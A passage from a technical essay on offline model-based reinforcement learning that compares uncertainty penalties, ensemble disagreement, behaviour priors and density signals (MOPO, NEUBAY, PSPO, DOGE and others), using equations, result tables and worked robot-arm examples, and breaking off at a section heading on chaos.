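The penalised return never exceeds the real return, and $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalised return of all policies. The model's estimate of the return of $\pi$ may be too low by up to $\lambda\epsilon_u(\pi)$.

Suppose one policy has a return of 90 and a total penalty of 10, and another has a return of 80 and a total penalty of 2. The bound subtracts twice the penalty from each return, which gives 70 for the first policy and 76 for the second, so the policy MOPO chooses must have a return of at least 76. The bound also applies to the old controller. The model should be fairly accurate along the controller's usual paths, so the controller's penalty should be small and MOPO's policy should do nearly as well or better.

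The bound has no term for how often a state occurs in the data. A policy that spends all its time in states absent from the data would pass, as long as $u$ were correctly small there.

### What MOPO penalises in practice

The implemented penalty is not disagreement. Each network in MOPO's ensemble outputs an average prediction and a standard deviation around it, and MOPO uses the largest of these standard deviations:

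$$u(s,a) = \max_i \lVert \Sigma_i(s,a) \rVert$$

This penalty does not depend on the gaps between the networks' average predictions, and even a single network could produce one like it. Yu and colleagues wanted their estimate to cover both missing knowledge and randomness, and they acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. A predicted standard deviation mostly measures randomness, so using it can penalise an outcome that is well understood but noisy.

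Later accounts often blur whether MOPO's penalty measures randomness or disagreement among models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the uncertainty in MOPO-style methods as typically epistemic and estimated from ensemble disagreement. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) correctly identifies the original penalty as an estimate of randomness, but wrongly says that Yu and colleagues tried no other. Their appendix tests a version that penalises the largest distance between any member's prediction and the ensemble average.

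On halfcheetah data of mixed quality, the average return was 6,406 with the predicted standard deviation as the penalty, 6,449 with disagreement and 6,409 with no penalty. The penalties mainly made the results more consistent. The spread between training runs fell from 429 without a penalty to 35 with the standard deviation and 115 with disagreement. On walker2d the two penalties scored 1,916 and 1,924, against 1,421 without one, but with spreads of over 600. Disagreement did somewhat worse than the standard deviation on two further tasks that required the agent to go beyond the data. Yu and colleagues also tried penalising the model's true error on halfcheetah, which is possible only in simulation. This scored 6,984, about 9% more than MOPO's own penalty, so a better signal could have raised the return only modestly there.

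The D4RL comparison between SGP and MOPO is therefore weaker evidence against disagreement than it looks. MOReL, which does use disagreement, averages 64.4 over 12 D4RL tasks in Kidambi and colleagues' table, while MOPO averages 36.6. But MOReL and MOPO also train their policies differently, and Ni and colleagues list MOPO at 70.3, so the details of each run probably matter at least as much as the choice of signal.

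### Two kinds of pessimism

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, offer the most direct mathematical argument for preferring uncertainty to closeness to the old controller. They start from a general bound on what a search loses by trusting imperfect scores. Let $f(x)$ be the real value of a plan, $\hat f(x)$ its score, $x^*$ the best plan and $\hat x$ the plan with the highest score. Then

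$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \min_x \big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \big) \;+\; \max_x \big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \big)$$

The minimum is small if at least one good plan has a score that is not much too low, but the maximum is small only if no plan has a score that is much too high. In the example of the 101 plans, the familiar plan is the best one and its score is correct, so the minimum is at most zero. The hundred worthless plans raise the maximum to about 2.5 on average. The argument for pessimism is that scoring plans too low does little harm as long as at least one good plan is not among them, whereas scoring even one plan much too high can do harm.

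Buckman and colleagues then compare two ways of being pessimistic. An uncertainty-aware method subtracts an upper limit on the error that the limited data could have caused at each state. If $U(\pi)$ is the total of these limits along a policy's path and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the penalty, the learned policy falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by at most

$$\min_\pi \big[\, J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) + (1+\alpha)\,U(\pi) \,\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\max_\pi U(\pi)$$

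Without a penalty ($\alpha = 0$), the guarantee is useful only if the data is informative about every possible policy. At $\alpha = 1$, the maximum disappears and data about one good policy is enough. The resulting bound has the same form as MOPO's.

A proximal method penalises a policy for choosing actions in different proportions from those in the data, which amounts to a behaviour prior used as a penalty. At each state it subtracts

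$$\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{TV}(\pi, \pi_D)}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\pi_D$ gives the recorded proportions and TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that the new policy has moved to other actions. The two methods respond differently to a log that combines a few expert runs with a great many random ones. Random runs drag the recorded proportions away from the expert's choices, so imitation gets worse. An uncertainty-aware method can still follow the expert, because the extra data does not make the expert's actions any less certain.

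### A behaviour prior as a crude uncertainty estimate

Buckman and colleagues show that the proximal penalty is itself an uncertainty penalty, with the least informative estimate of uncertainty that is still valid. The derivation starts by splitting the uncertainty of any policy into two parts:

$$U(\pi) = U(\pi_D) + \text{discounted sum of } \sum_a \big[\pi(a|s) - \pi_D(a|s)\big]\,\big[u(s,a) + \gamma\,U'(s,a)\big]$$

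Here $u(s,a)$ is the uncertainty about one action, and $U'(s,a)$ is the uncertainty that follows if the agent then behaves as in the data. The term $U(\pi_D)$ is the same for every candidate policy, so omitting it does not change which policy is chosen.

Now replace $u(s,a)$ with the largest value it could possibly have. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no return exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so no estimate of a return can be wrong by more than that. Errors of this size at every step add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which limits $U'$. The second bracket is then at most

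$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2} = \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Multiplying this by the share of probability that the policy has moved gives the proximal penalty. Each step keeps the upper bound valid, but replacing $u$ discards all information about which actions the data covers well.

The loss is large. Suppose that in one state the old controller lifted at normal speed 95,000 times and slowly 5,000 times, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9, so no return exceeds 10. A policy that always lifts slowly moves 95% of the probability to the slow lift, and at $\alpha = 1$ its penalty is 95 for that one step. By contrast, with 1,000 state-action pairs in total and 95% confidence, a standard statistical bound called Hoeffding's inequality limits the uncertainty about the slow lift to 0.33.

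Reducing $\alpha$ helps only once it is below $1-\gamma$, because above that the method only imitates the old controller. Choosing $\alpha$ well would require trying policies in the real system, which is not allowed in the offline setting. A designer could instead shrink the penalty as the data grows, but Buckman and colleagues argue that a principled rule for this would need an uncertainty estimate anyway.

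With a hundred times as many records in the same proportions, the statistical bound falls from 0.33 to 0.033, but the proximal penalty stays at 95. The agent could know exactly what a slow lift does, and that it is better, and still avoid it because the old controller seldom chose it. A proximal method may therefore fail to reach the optimal policy, even with infinite data.

### Where the two signals coincide

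Buckman and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-aware methods are strictly better than proximal ones. The proof covers penalties based on how often the old controller chose each action. It does not count against every density signal, because the statistical bound in the example is one. For $K$ state-action pairs, $N$ records, an allowed failure probability $\delta$ and a recorded share $\hat p(s,a)$ for each pair, the bound is

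$$u(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2N\,\hat p(s,a)}}$$

with a cap at $1/(1-\gamma)$. The only quantity in it that varies from pair to pair is the joint density $\hat p(s,a)$. Below the cap, ranking pairs from most to least certain is therefore the same as ranking them from most to least common. The bound differs from a plain density only in that it also contains $N$, so the penalty fades as records accumulate.

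Ensemble disagreement behaves almost the same way in this setting. If each member estimates the chance of a slip from its own resample of $n$ logged grips, the estimates have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the share of logged grips that slipped. For 400 grips, this is about 1 percentage point at a 5% slip rate and 2.5 points at 50%. Disagreement falls with the count just as the statistical bound does, but it also depends on how variable the outcome is. It ranks pairs with equally variable outcomes exactly as density does.

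All of this assumes a table in which each pair has its own entry and the records of one pair carry no information about any other. A neural network generalises from one pair to another, which allows the two signals to differ.

### Gridworld and MinAtar

Buckman and colleagues first tested their predictions on a gridworld, a small maze of squares where exact counts are available. In one experiment, they kept the data at 2,000 transitions and varied the controller that collected it from random to optimal. In the other, they varied the amount of data from 1 to 200,000 transitions, using a controller that acted at random half the time and optimally otherwise.

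The results broadly matched the theory. The uncertainty-aware method did best and approached the optimum as the dataset grew. The method without pessimism also approached the optimum with enough data, but it did badly when the data came from a nearly deterministic controller, which leaves many states unrecorded. The proximal method did somewhat better than plain imitation but levelled off below the optimum.

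They then tested neural networks on four games from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, using datasets of 500,000 transitions each. The pessimistic method here was the proximal one, which imitated near-optimal data well and improved somewhat on the old controller when the data was more varied. In Freeway, however, it barely beat imitation, while the method without pessimism was nearly optimal at intermediate levels of randomness. The MinAtar experiments support pessimism in general, and Freeway illustrates the drawback of staying close to the old controller. The experiments do not test whether uncertainty is the better basis for a penalty, because they included no uncertainty-aware method.

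Buckman and colleagues left it out because they knew of no way to compute a valid uncertainty for a neural network, apart from the trivial limit of $1/(1-\gamma)$. Updating a network on one state changes its estimates for others, so the number of records at a state no longer determines how accurate the estimate for that state is. They thought existing techniques, including ensembles, roughly captured the intuitive idea of uncertainty but were not rigorous enough for a guarantee. Until a rigorous technique existed, only proximal methods would have a theoretical basis, though the same paper advises researchers to stop working on them.

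Since then the practical estimates have improved more than the theory. Ni and colleagues use 100 models where earlier methods used about five, and their average score on 12 D4RL tasks falls from 80.1 to 65.9 when they use only five. On one halfcheetah dataset, they report a rank correlation of 0.80 between disagreement and the model's accumulated error. Both tend to grow as an imagined run gets longer, which may explain part of the correlation. There is still no provable upper limit for ordinary neural networks, so WOMBET has to assume one, and Ni and colleagues list better uncertainty estimates as future work.

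### Acting on uncertainty instead of penalising it

Ni and colleagues accept that disagreement reveals missing knowledge but object to penalising it. In their slot-machine example, a large enough penalty makes the agent play the recorded arm for ever, even if the other arm pays far more. They propose that the agent should maximise its average return over all the models that fit the data, and should remember what has happened so far so that it can adapt. The two objectives are

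$$\text{pessimist: } \max_\pi \min_m J(\pi, m) \qquad\qquad \text{Bayesian: } \max_\pi \mathbb{E}_m\, J(\pi, m)$$

where $m$ ranges over the plausible models. The approach is called Bayesian because it treats the true model as uncertain and gives each candidate a probability.

Suppose the agent has 100 plays and the unknown arm pays out either 90% or 10% of the time, with equal probability. Always playing the recorded arm wins 50 times on average. An agent that tries the unknown arm ten times and then settles on the better arm wins about 90 times if the unknown arm pays out 90% of the time, a gain of 40, and about 46 times if it pays out 10% of the time, a loss of 4. Its average is 68 wins.

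NEUBAY, the method that Ni and colleagues built on this idea, trains a policy with memory inside the ensemble. Each imagined run uses one model, picked at random, from start to finish, so the policy learns to infer which model it is in. NEUBAY applies no penalty for disagreement, but it stops a run once disagreement exceeds the highest level found in the data. Unlike MOReL's HALT state, this cut-off still credits the agent with the rewards it expects afterwards.

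Those expected rewards come from a value estimate that tends to be too high, so NEUBAY needs long runs. At a discount of 0.99 per step, the estimate keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps but only 5% after 300. NEUBAY often simulates between 64 and 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues lowered the cut-off, which shortened the runs, the D4RL average fell from 80.1 to as low as 22.5.

NEUBAY achieved the best average score yet on 7 of 33 datasets, though only 3 of those improvements were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 with narrow coverage. On the D4RL locomotion tasks, it averaged 80.1, compared with 83.6 for the best penalised method.

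Ni and colleagues also added a disagreement penalty to NEUBAY and changed nothing else. The table gives average scores at different penalty weights. It covers D4RL's running robots, NeoRL (similar robots with less varied data), Adroit (handling objects) and AntMaze (a four-legged robot in a maze).

| Tasks | No penalty | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion (12) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
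| NeoRL locomotion (9) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
| Adroit (3) | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| AntMaze (4) | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

Average scores are highest with no penalty or a small one, but individual results differ widely. On the hopper with medium data, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. The comparison also favours NEUBAY, because Ni and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned without a penalty. They tuned those settings by measuring performance in the real environment, which is common in this field but impossible for a designer working truly offline.

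*Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang et al., 2026) also drops the disagreement penalty. Its method, PSPO, draws imagined transitions from ten models and gives more weight to models whose predictions are consistent with the agent's current value estimates. PSPO averaged 91.2 over 18 D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for the best competing method, and had the highest score on 13 of them. The returns it predicted were consistently higher than the real ones, so it does not provide the kind of lower bound that MOPO aims for.

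PSPO still penalises departures from the old controller's behaviour, so it is more cautious than its description as "pessimism-free" suggests. Removing that penalty lowered the score in every case, by 5% to 79%. PSPO's weighting can also leave very little of the ensemble in use. On the halfcheetah, at the recommended setting, the ten models were equivalent to only 1.3 to 2 models. Because the weights depend on the agent's own value estimates, a model can also gain weight by being consistent with a wrong estimate.

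Jeong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reflect-then-Plan*, apply the Bayesian idea to a planner. During operation, a network uses the transitions seen so far to update a belief about how the environment works. The planner then samples action sequences, gives more weight to those with higher predicted returns and averages over the belief. Jeong and colleagues report that this improves policies from several offline methods, including when the dynamics have changed or data is scarce. But the planner samples these actions from a policy already trained offline, usually a conservative one, so caution comes from that policy instead.

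### The pessimists' reply

Researchers still use these safeguards, which supports part of the pessimists' case. NEUBAY limits disagreement, PSPO stays near the old controller and Reflect-then-Plan starts from a cautious policy. The underlying worry is that a model will predict high rewards in regions its data doesn't cover, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says offline learning therefore has a stricter safety requirement. Ni and colleagues themselves recommend their method where the agent can adapt during use, and say designers can bring penalties back where safety is critical.

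Whether it makes sense to test an unknown option depends on how much damage a bad test does. Suppose that in the bad case, the first pull of the unknown arm breaks the slot machine. Trying that arm then yields either 90 wins or none, an average of 45, which is worse than the familiar arm's 50. A Bayesian agent would also refuse this gamble if half its models predicted the breakage. But models trained only on records without a breakage may never predict one. A disagreement penalty could still keep the agent away from the unknown arm, because the models would disagree about how often it pays.

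## Rare states that the model predicts well

A planner that avoids every rare state also avoids the rare states that its model predicts well. How much performance it loses depends on how strongly rarity and uncertainty are correlated. In a few simple models, ranking all states by rarity gives the same order as ranking them by uncertainty.

### When both signals give the same ranking

In a table with a separate entry for every state-action pair, the statistical bound from Buckman and colleagues ranks pairs just as density does. If a pair appears $n$ times among $N$ records, and the model averages outcomes that vary with standard deviation $\sigma$, then

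$$\text{density} = \frac{n}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

A state's density depends on its share of the visits in a log, while the standard error of its estimated average outcome depends on the number of visits. A state with a frequency of 0.0001 in a log of 10 million records has 1,000 visits, but a state with a frequency of 0.01 in a log of 1,000 records has only 10. If outcomes vary equally in both states, the model's estimate for the first is ten times more precise, even though that state is a hundred times rarer.

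A planner usually works from a single log, where this mismatch cannot change the ranking, but it can change what the planner does when the log grows. Suppose the parcel arm has a million records, and 1,000 of them show a parcel gripped by the corner. Engineers then add 9 million records of mid-box grips from other warehouses. The density of corner grips falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, so a cut-off of 0.0005 now forbids a grip that it used to allow, although the arm knows as much about that grip as before. (The smoothed distance in Score-Guided Planning avoids this problem, because it sums over the records instead of averaging, so extra records never make a state look further away.)

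Linear regression gives a similar result for states that no record matches exactly. Suppose the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero with covariance $\Sigma$, and the outcome is a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. Least squares estimates the weights with covariance $\sigma^2(X^\top X)^{-1}$, where $X$ lists the recorded inputs, and with many records $X^\top X$ is close to $N\Sigma$. The variance of the prediction at $x$ is then

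$$\operatorname{Var}[\hat y(x)] \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,m(x)^2, \qquad m(x)^2 = x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$$

The quantity $m(x)$ is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $x$ lies from the centre of the data in units of the data's own spread. The Gaussian density depends on the same quantity:

$$-\log p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m(x)^2 + \text{constant}$$

A penalty on low log density and a penalty on prediction variance therefore rank all states identically and differ only in the factor $2\sigma^2/N$. That factor depends on the noise and the dataset size, so it determines whether a rare state is a problem. In one dimension, only about one Gaussian draw in 1.7 million falls at a distance of 5 or more, so a dataset of 10,000 records almost certainly contains no such state. With noise of 2 cm, the model still predicts the average outcome at a distance of 5 to within about 0.1 cm (one standard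 error), if the relationship stays linear that far out.

### The Gaussian-process case

A Gaussian process drops the assumption of a straight line. It treats the unknown function as random, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ specifies how strongly the outcomes at two points should resemble each other. For recorded inputs $X$ without noise, the remaining variance at a new point is

$$v(x) = k(x,x) - k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,k(X,x)$$

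where $K$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of records. With a single record at distance $d$ and a Gaussian kernel of width $\ell$, this becomes $1 - \exp(-d^2/\ell^2)$. A kernel density estimate with the same width has a relative height of $h = \exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$ at that point, so the variance is exactly $1 - h^2$. It rises as the density falls.

With many noisy records the relationship is less exact but has the same direction. *Relating Leverage Scores and Density using Regularized Christoffel Functions* (2018) studies leverage, which in kernel regression is proportional to the prediction variance at a recorded point. In $d$ dimensions, with functions of smoothness $s$, leverage varies roughly as density to the power $d/(2s) - 1$. If $d$ and $s$ are both 2, a point with one hundredth the density has ten times the variance, compared with a hundred times in the table of separate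 averages. The kernel method's variance grows less because the method draws on a wider neighbourhood where records are sparse.

The formula for $v(x)$ does not include the recorded outcomes, so once an engineer has fixed the kernel, the variance depends only on where the records are, just as a density does. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (Zanger, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for ensembles of infinitely wide neural networks. Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose weights are random and fixed. The copying error is small near the recorded inputs and larger elsewhere, so engineers use it as a novelty score. The copied outputs do not depend on the environment's dynamics, yet the average squared copying error equals the ensemble's variance, up to a constant factor.

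In that limit, disagreement is a measure of novelty, but it can still differ from density because the kernel determines which points count as close. Suppose a kernel encodes that the conveyor belt repeats its motion every 10 seconds. The variance 10 seconds after a record is then as low as at the record itself, while a density computed from clock time would show no data there. Real networks have finite width and learn from the outcomes which features of a state matter. Zanger and colleagues leave that case open, and disagreement could then contain information that a density signal lacks.

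### Predicting between the records

The match in linear regression also depended on the data forming a single Gaussian cloud. Suppose the arm's log contains equal numbers of 1 kg and 9 kg parcels and no others, and a straight line with a constant term predicts how far the arm sags under a weight of $w$ kilograms. The variance of the prediction is

$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{\sigma^2}{N}\left(1 + \frac{(w-5)^2}{16}\right)$$

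This variance is $2\sigma^2/N$ at the recorded weights but only $\sigma^2/N$ at 5 kg, where there are no records. At 13 kg it rises to $5\sigma^2/N$. The nearest-neighbour distance is the same for 5 kg and 13 kg, since each is 4 kg from the closest record. The variance is lower at 5 kg because that weight lies between the recorded weights, so errors in the slope of the line matter less there.

The points that lie between records in this sense, which are all the weighted averages of recorded points, form the data's convex hull. Li, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *When Data Geometry Meets Deep Function*, tested whether neural networks are also more accurate inside it. Their agent moved along a line from −10 to 10, by up to one unit per step, and earned more reward the closer it came to 10. They trained networks on differently shaped sets of records to estimate the long-run value of each move.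 Errors tended to be low inside the hull or near its edge, and larger further out.

These networks estimated values, whereas a dynamics model predicts the next state, so the result carries over only by analogy. The accompanying theorem also supports the hull less directly than the experiment does. For very wide networks, it limits how much the estimate $Q$ at a new point $x$ can differ from the estimate at the nearest record $x_c$:

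$$|Q(x) - Q(x_c)| \;\le\; C\left(\sqrt{\min(\|x\|,\|x_c\|)}\,\sqrt{d} + 2d\right)$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two points and $C$ is a constant. If $C$ is 1 and the smaller norm is 4, the limit is 0.22 at a distance of 0.01 and 4 at a distance of 1. The formula is the same wherever $x$ lies, although distances inside the hull cannot exceed the size of the dataset's region. The theorem limits how fast the network's output can change, but not how fast the true value changes.

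Li and colleagues built DOGE on this idea. It trains a network to estimate how far an action lies, on average, from the recorded actions in a given state. The policy's average distance must stay below the average in the data. Outside the hull, the slope of this distance points back inside. The policy can choose unrecorded actions that lie between recorded ones. To test this, the team deleted the records from two small areas on the route to the goal in AntMaze, where a simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze. Three standard methods then performed severely worse, while DOGE stayed competitive. Tightening the distance limit to the 30% quantile of the data left too few good policies to choose from.

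DOGE is a distance method, so its success is stronger evidence against strict limits on leaving the data than against using distance. Predictions inside the hull can still be wrong, as they were in the hole between recorded positions in Suh and colleagues' flat world. In high dimensions, the hull may also cover little of what the agent could encounter. To enclose a 20-dimensional box completely, a dataset would need a record at each of the box's roughly one million corners.

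### Tasks that reward leaving the data

Yu and colleagues designed two tasks in which the best behaviour differs from what the old controller did. For halfcheetah-jump, they recorded a two-legged robot learning to run, then recalculated the rewards to favour height as well as speed. For ant-angle, they recorded a four-legged robot learning to run straight ahead, then recalculated the rewards to favour running at an angle of 30 degrees. They compared MOPO with BEAR and two versions of BRAC, which have no dynamics model and keep the policy close to the old controller's actions.

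| Average return | halfcheetah-jump | ant-angle |
|---|---|---|
| Average run in the data | −1,023 | 867 |
| Best run in the data | 1,809 | 2,312 |
| BEAR | 17 | 1,658 |
| BRAC-p | 1,070 | 1,807 |
| BRAC-v | 871 | 2,333 |
| MOPO, usual penalty | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| MOPO, disagreement penalty | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| MOPO, no penalty | −981 | 19 |

On the jumping task, MOPO with its usual penalty on the predicted standard deviation more than doubled the best return in the data. With a penalty on disagreement instead, it nearly doubled that return. No method that stayed close to the old controller matched the best run in the data. The evidence from ant-angle is much weaker. MOPO led BRAC-v by 198 points, but the spread between training runs was nearly 140 for each method, and MOPO with the disagreement penalty scored below the best run in the data.

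The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of MOPO's penalty, because BEAR and BRAC lack both the penalty and the dynamics model. MBPO, which MOPO builds on, has a dynamics model but no penalty. It averaged 2,971 on the jumping task, so the model alone may account for much of the gain there. However, MBPO was less reliable, with a spread of 1,262 compared with MOPO's 144, and it scored only 14 on ant-angle. A dynamics model can help a policy succeed outside its data, but in these tests it did so reliably only with a penalty for uncertainty.

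Yu and colleagues also tested how far MOPO could generalise by changing the ant's target angle. At 45 degrees, MOPO averaged 2,571, compared with 3,169 for the best run in the data. At 60 degrees it averaged 841, about the same as the average recorded run, and at 90 degrees it averaged −503. They conclude that MOPO cannot generalise when a task requires states completely outside the data. None of these tests measured the density of the states that the policies visited, so they do not show how rare a state had to be for the predictions to fail.

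*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) repeated the jumping test and added a harder version. Methods with a dynamics model again did much better than methods without one, and the best average returns were 5,218 on the original task and 4,868 on the harder one. The paper also suggests that leaving the data helps some robots and not others because the halfcheetah and the two-legged walker tolerate unfamiliar actions, whereas an unfamiliar action often ends the one-legged hopper's run.

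### Loosening a behaviour prior

MOPP, Zhan and colleagues' planner with a wider behaviour prior, uses disagreement to decide which departures from the old controller to accept. A network predicts an average action and a standard deviation for each part of that action. MOPP then multiplies all the standard deviations by the same factor, so that the largest reaches a chosen width. If the old controller's standard deviations were 0.1 for wrist angle and 0.02 for lifting speed, a width of 0.5 would raise them to 0.5 and 0.1. The search becomes five times wider but still varies the speed less than the angle, as the old controller did.

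MOPP samples actions in batches and keeps the one in each batch with the highest estimated long-run value under the old controller's policy. It measures disagreement much as MOReL does, using three models, and discards a plan if the disagreement at any step exceeds a threshold.

Zhan and colleagues set the threshold at about the 85th percentile of the disagreement in the recorded data. About 15% of the recorded steps would therefore fail the test, while an unrecorded step passes if the models agree on it. A density threshold would give the opposite result for many of these steps. In a test on the two-legged walker, a threshold of 2 gave the best results with little variation, while a strict threshold of 0.1 and a loose one of 10 both hurt performance.

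On Adroit, a set of tasks in which a simulated hand uses tools and moves objects, MOPP scored higher than the stricter planner MBOP in 10 of 12 cases. Many of these datasets cover a narrow range of expert behaviour. A wider search could help most on such data, but the models also have the least to learn from. MOPP's margins were often small, and MBOP scored much higher on one hammering dataset (14.8 against 2.8). As in the earlier comparison, differences between the planners' networks may explain part of the result.

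### When agreement is only a shared assumption

Defenders of density signals can reply that agreement far from the data may show only that the models share an assumption. Suppose the arm's sag is proportional to the parcel's weight up to 12 kg, but a joint slips by 3 cm under anything heavier. With 10,000 records and noise of 2 mm, straight-line models fitted to resamples of the log would predict the sag at 13 kg with a standard deviation of about 0.04 mm. They would agree this closely because they are all straight lines, and no record in the log could have revealed the slip.

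The variance formulas above have the same weakness. They describe how much predictions would vary if the chosen kernel or network suited the environment, and the recorded outcomes cannot correct them. Logs from an arm with a sound joint and an arm whose joint slips above 12 kg would give the same variance at 13 kg.

Being close to the data does not protect against this either. *ACWM-Phys* (2026), a set of tests for video models of physical interaction, includes a simulated rope. The training ropes are between 2.0 and 2.8 metres long, and the test rope is 3.1 metres. It is only 30 cm longer than the longest training rope, but according to the paper it deforms in a qualitatively different way. A distance penalty would be small for this rope unless the designer already knew how much length mattered.

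The reply is strongest when nobody has a reason to trust the shared assumption. An engineer who knows that the arm's steel bends in proportion to load, and knows the weight at which the joint slips, has a reason beyond the ensemble's agreement to trust a straight-line prediction. Without such knowledge, a planner that relies on agreement is assuming that the pattern continues. Relying on density avoids that assumption but makes the planner cautious in every rare state, including those where the pattern does continue.

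### Recent tests of extrapolation

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 bear on how often models predict rare states well. In the most controlled of these, *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) trained dynamics models on four simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block to a target, and tested them on new goals in the same environments. In one variant, the agent has to steer around the block that it always approached in training.

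To separate unfamiliar combinations from unfamiliar positions or actions, the test required each position and each action to be common in the training data on its own. One check required at least 95% of the test samples to have a density above the 1st percentile of training-sample density. A separate density estimate for states and actions together then measured how rare the combinations were. A joint density penalty would therefore discourage a planner from choosing these combinations.

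Nam and colleagues gave some models the true positions and angles instead of images, which removes vision errors. When the new goal involved only movement through free space, planning succeeded at least as often as on the original task. Planning got worse when the goal involved handling objects, and prediction errors often rose by a factor of ten to a thousand.

The paper's explanation is that a motor command moves the agent in much the same way anywhere in free space, but during contact its effect depends on the exact arrangement of the agent and the object. Suppose a state and action together have six parts, each with ten possible values. A model that treats every combination separately needs data on a million combinations. If the next value of each part depends on only two of the six, the model needs to learn only six tables of 100 entries each. A log can cover all 600 entries while missing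 nearly all of the million combinations. Nam and colleagues prove a version of this, in which a new combination requires no extrapolation if the model has learned the right relationships and the data covers the few inputs that matter for each part.

A model can also learn the wrong relationships from data in which certain states and actions always occur together. In the block-pushing data, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it, so a model can predict these steps without using the action. To test for this, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, substituted other actions and measured how much the model's internal representation of the outcome changed. It changed less where the experts' goal left them little choice of action. This does not prove that the predictions were wrong, and the test examined one model at a time. But any model trained on the same log could learn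 the same shortcut, and an ensemble of them would then agree that the agent moves towards the block whatever action it takes.

A model can also predict well far beyond its training data when its design suits the problem. *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) studied a pendulum that swings above three magnets and settles at one of them. The study used reservoir computers, which are networks in which only the output connections learn, and trained them only on swings that ended at one particular magnet. In many settings, these networks were about as accurate at predicting where a new swing would end as networks trained on swings to all three magnets. They first had to observe the start of each new swing, and some of their predicted swings ended at a resting place that does not exist.

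*Learning How the World Evolves* (2026) trained a video model on moving red balls and tested it on balls with the texture of the Earth. The model predicts how the motion changes instead of predicting each image directly, and it still followed the correct motion where a standard model failed. The tests used only simple simulated scenes, and according to the paper, the method may miss processes that show up in appearance, such as a gradual colour change. *DWM* (2026) separates the effect of an action from the effect of the surroundings. After training at one setting of simulated gravity, the model represented the effects of actions in almost the same way at two other settings, with a cosine similarity of 0.9991, where 1 means an identical direction.

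In both cases, a density signal computed from the raw images could classify every test scene as unfamiliar, while one computed from the model's representation might not if that representation left out texture or gravity. Part of the dispute over whether to use density or disagreement is therefore about which features of a state to use when measuring density.

The main evidence that models predict rare states poorly comes from *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026). Hansen and Wang trained a video model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and found that its failures were concentrated where the data was sparse, especially at the edges of the region the recorded agents had visited. In a new maze, for example, the model could reproduce the agent and the goal correctly but draw the walls of a maze from its training data, so every later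 prediction started from the wrong maze. As few as 50 additional runs were enough to adapt the model to an entirely new environment, which supports the view that missing data caused the failures.

Even when failures are concentrated among rare states, the model may predict most rare states correctly. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 states are rare, and that the model fails on 200 of the rare states and 50 of the others. Rare states then account for 80% of the failures, but the model predicts 80% of the rare states correctly. A planner that avoided all rare states would prevent 200 failures but give up 800 usable states. When Hansen and Wang ran the model repeatedly from different random noise, they also found that its error rose with the variation between its predictions. This variation could help a planner identify the 200 states where the model fails, as long as the model does not make the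 same mistake on every run.

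## Common states that are noisy or chaotic

A state can also be common in the data but still hard to predict. In a noisy state, outcomes vary no matter how many records the agent has. A chaotic state fully determines the next one, but small errors grow until predictions a few steps ahead are worthless. Noise and chaos can look alike, but they affect density and disagreement differently.

### A coin toss in a familiar state

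Suppose the jerk of the conveyor belt throws every parcel one unit to the left (−1) or right (+1), with equal probability. A model that minimises squared error learns the average, 0. If each member of an ensemble learns from its own $n$ throws, the members' predictions have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.1 for 100 throws and 0.01 for 10,000. Their disagreement approaches zero as the data grows, but every parcel still lands about one unit from the prediction.

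Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, encouraged an agent to explore by rewarding it for visiting states where its models disagreed. An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching random events, because the error never falls. Disagreement does fall, so an agent rewarded for it moves on. A cautious planner avoids states where its models disagree, so once it has enough data on a random event such as a coin toss, disagreement no longer gives it a reason to avoid that event.

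Now suppose a parcel must stay in the centre to pass under a scanner. The starting state is common and the models all predict that the parcel will stay put, so neither signal penalises the plan, even though it fails every time. The model should be fixed first. If it predicted both outcomes with their odds, the planner could average their rewards and correctly score the plan as a failure. A model that outputs a Gaussian, as the members of MOPO's ensemble do, fixes only part of the problem. With a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, it still gives the parcel a 38% chance of landing within half a unit of the centre, and every member makes the same mistake.

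### Chaos in the logistic map

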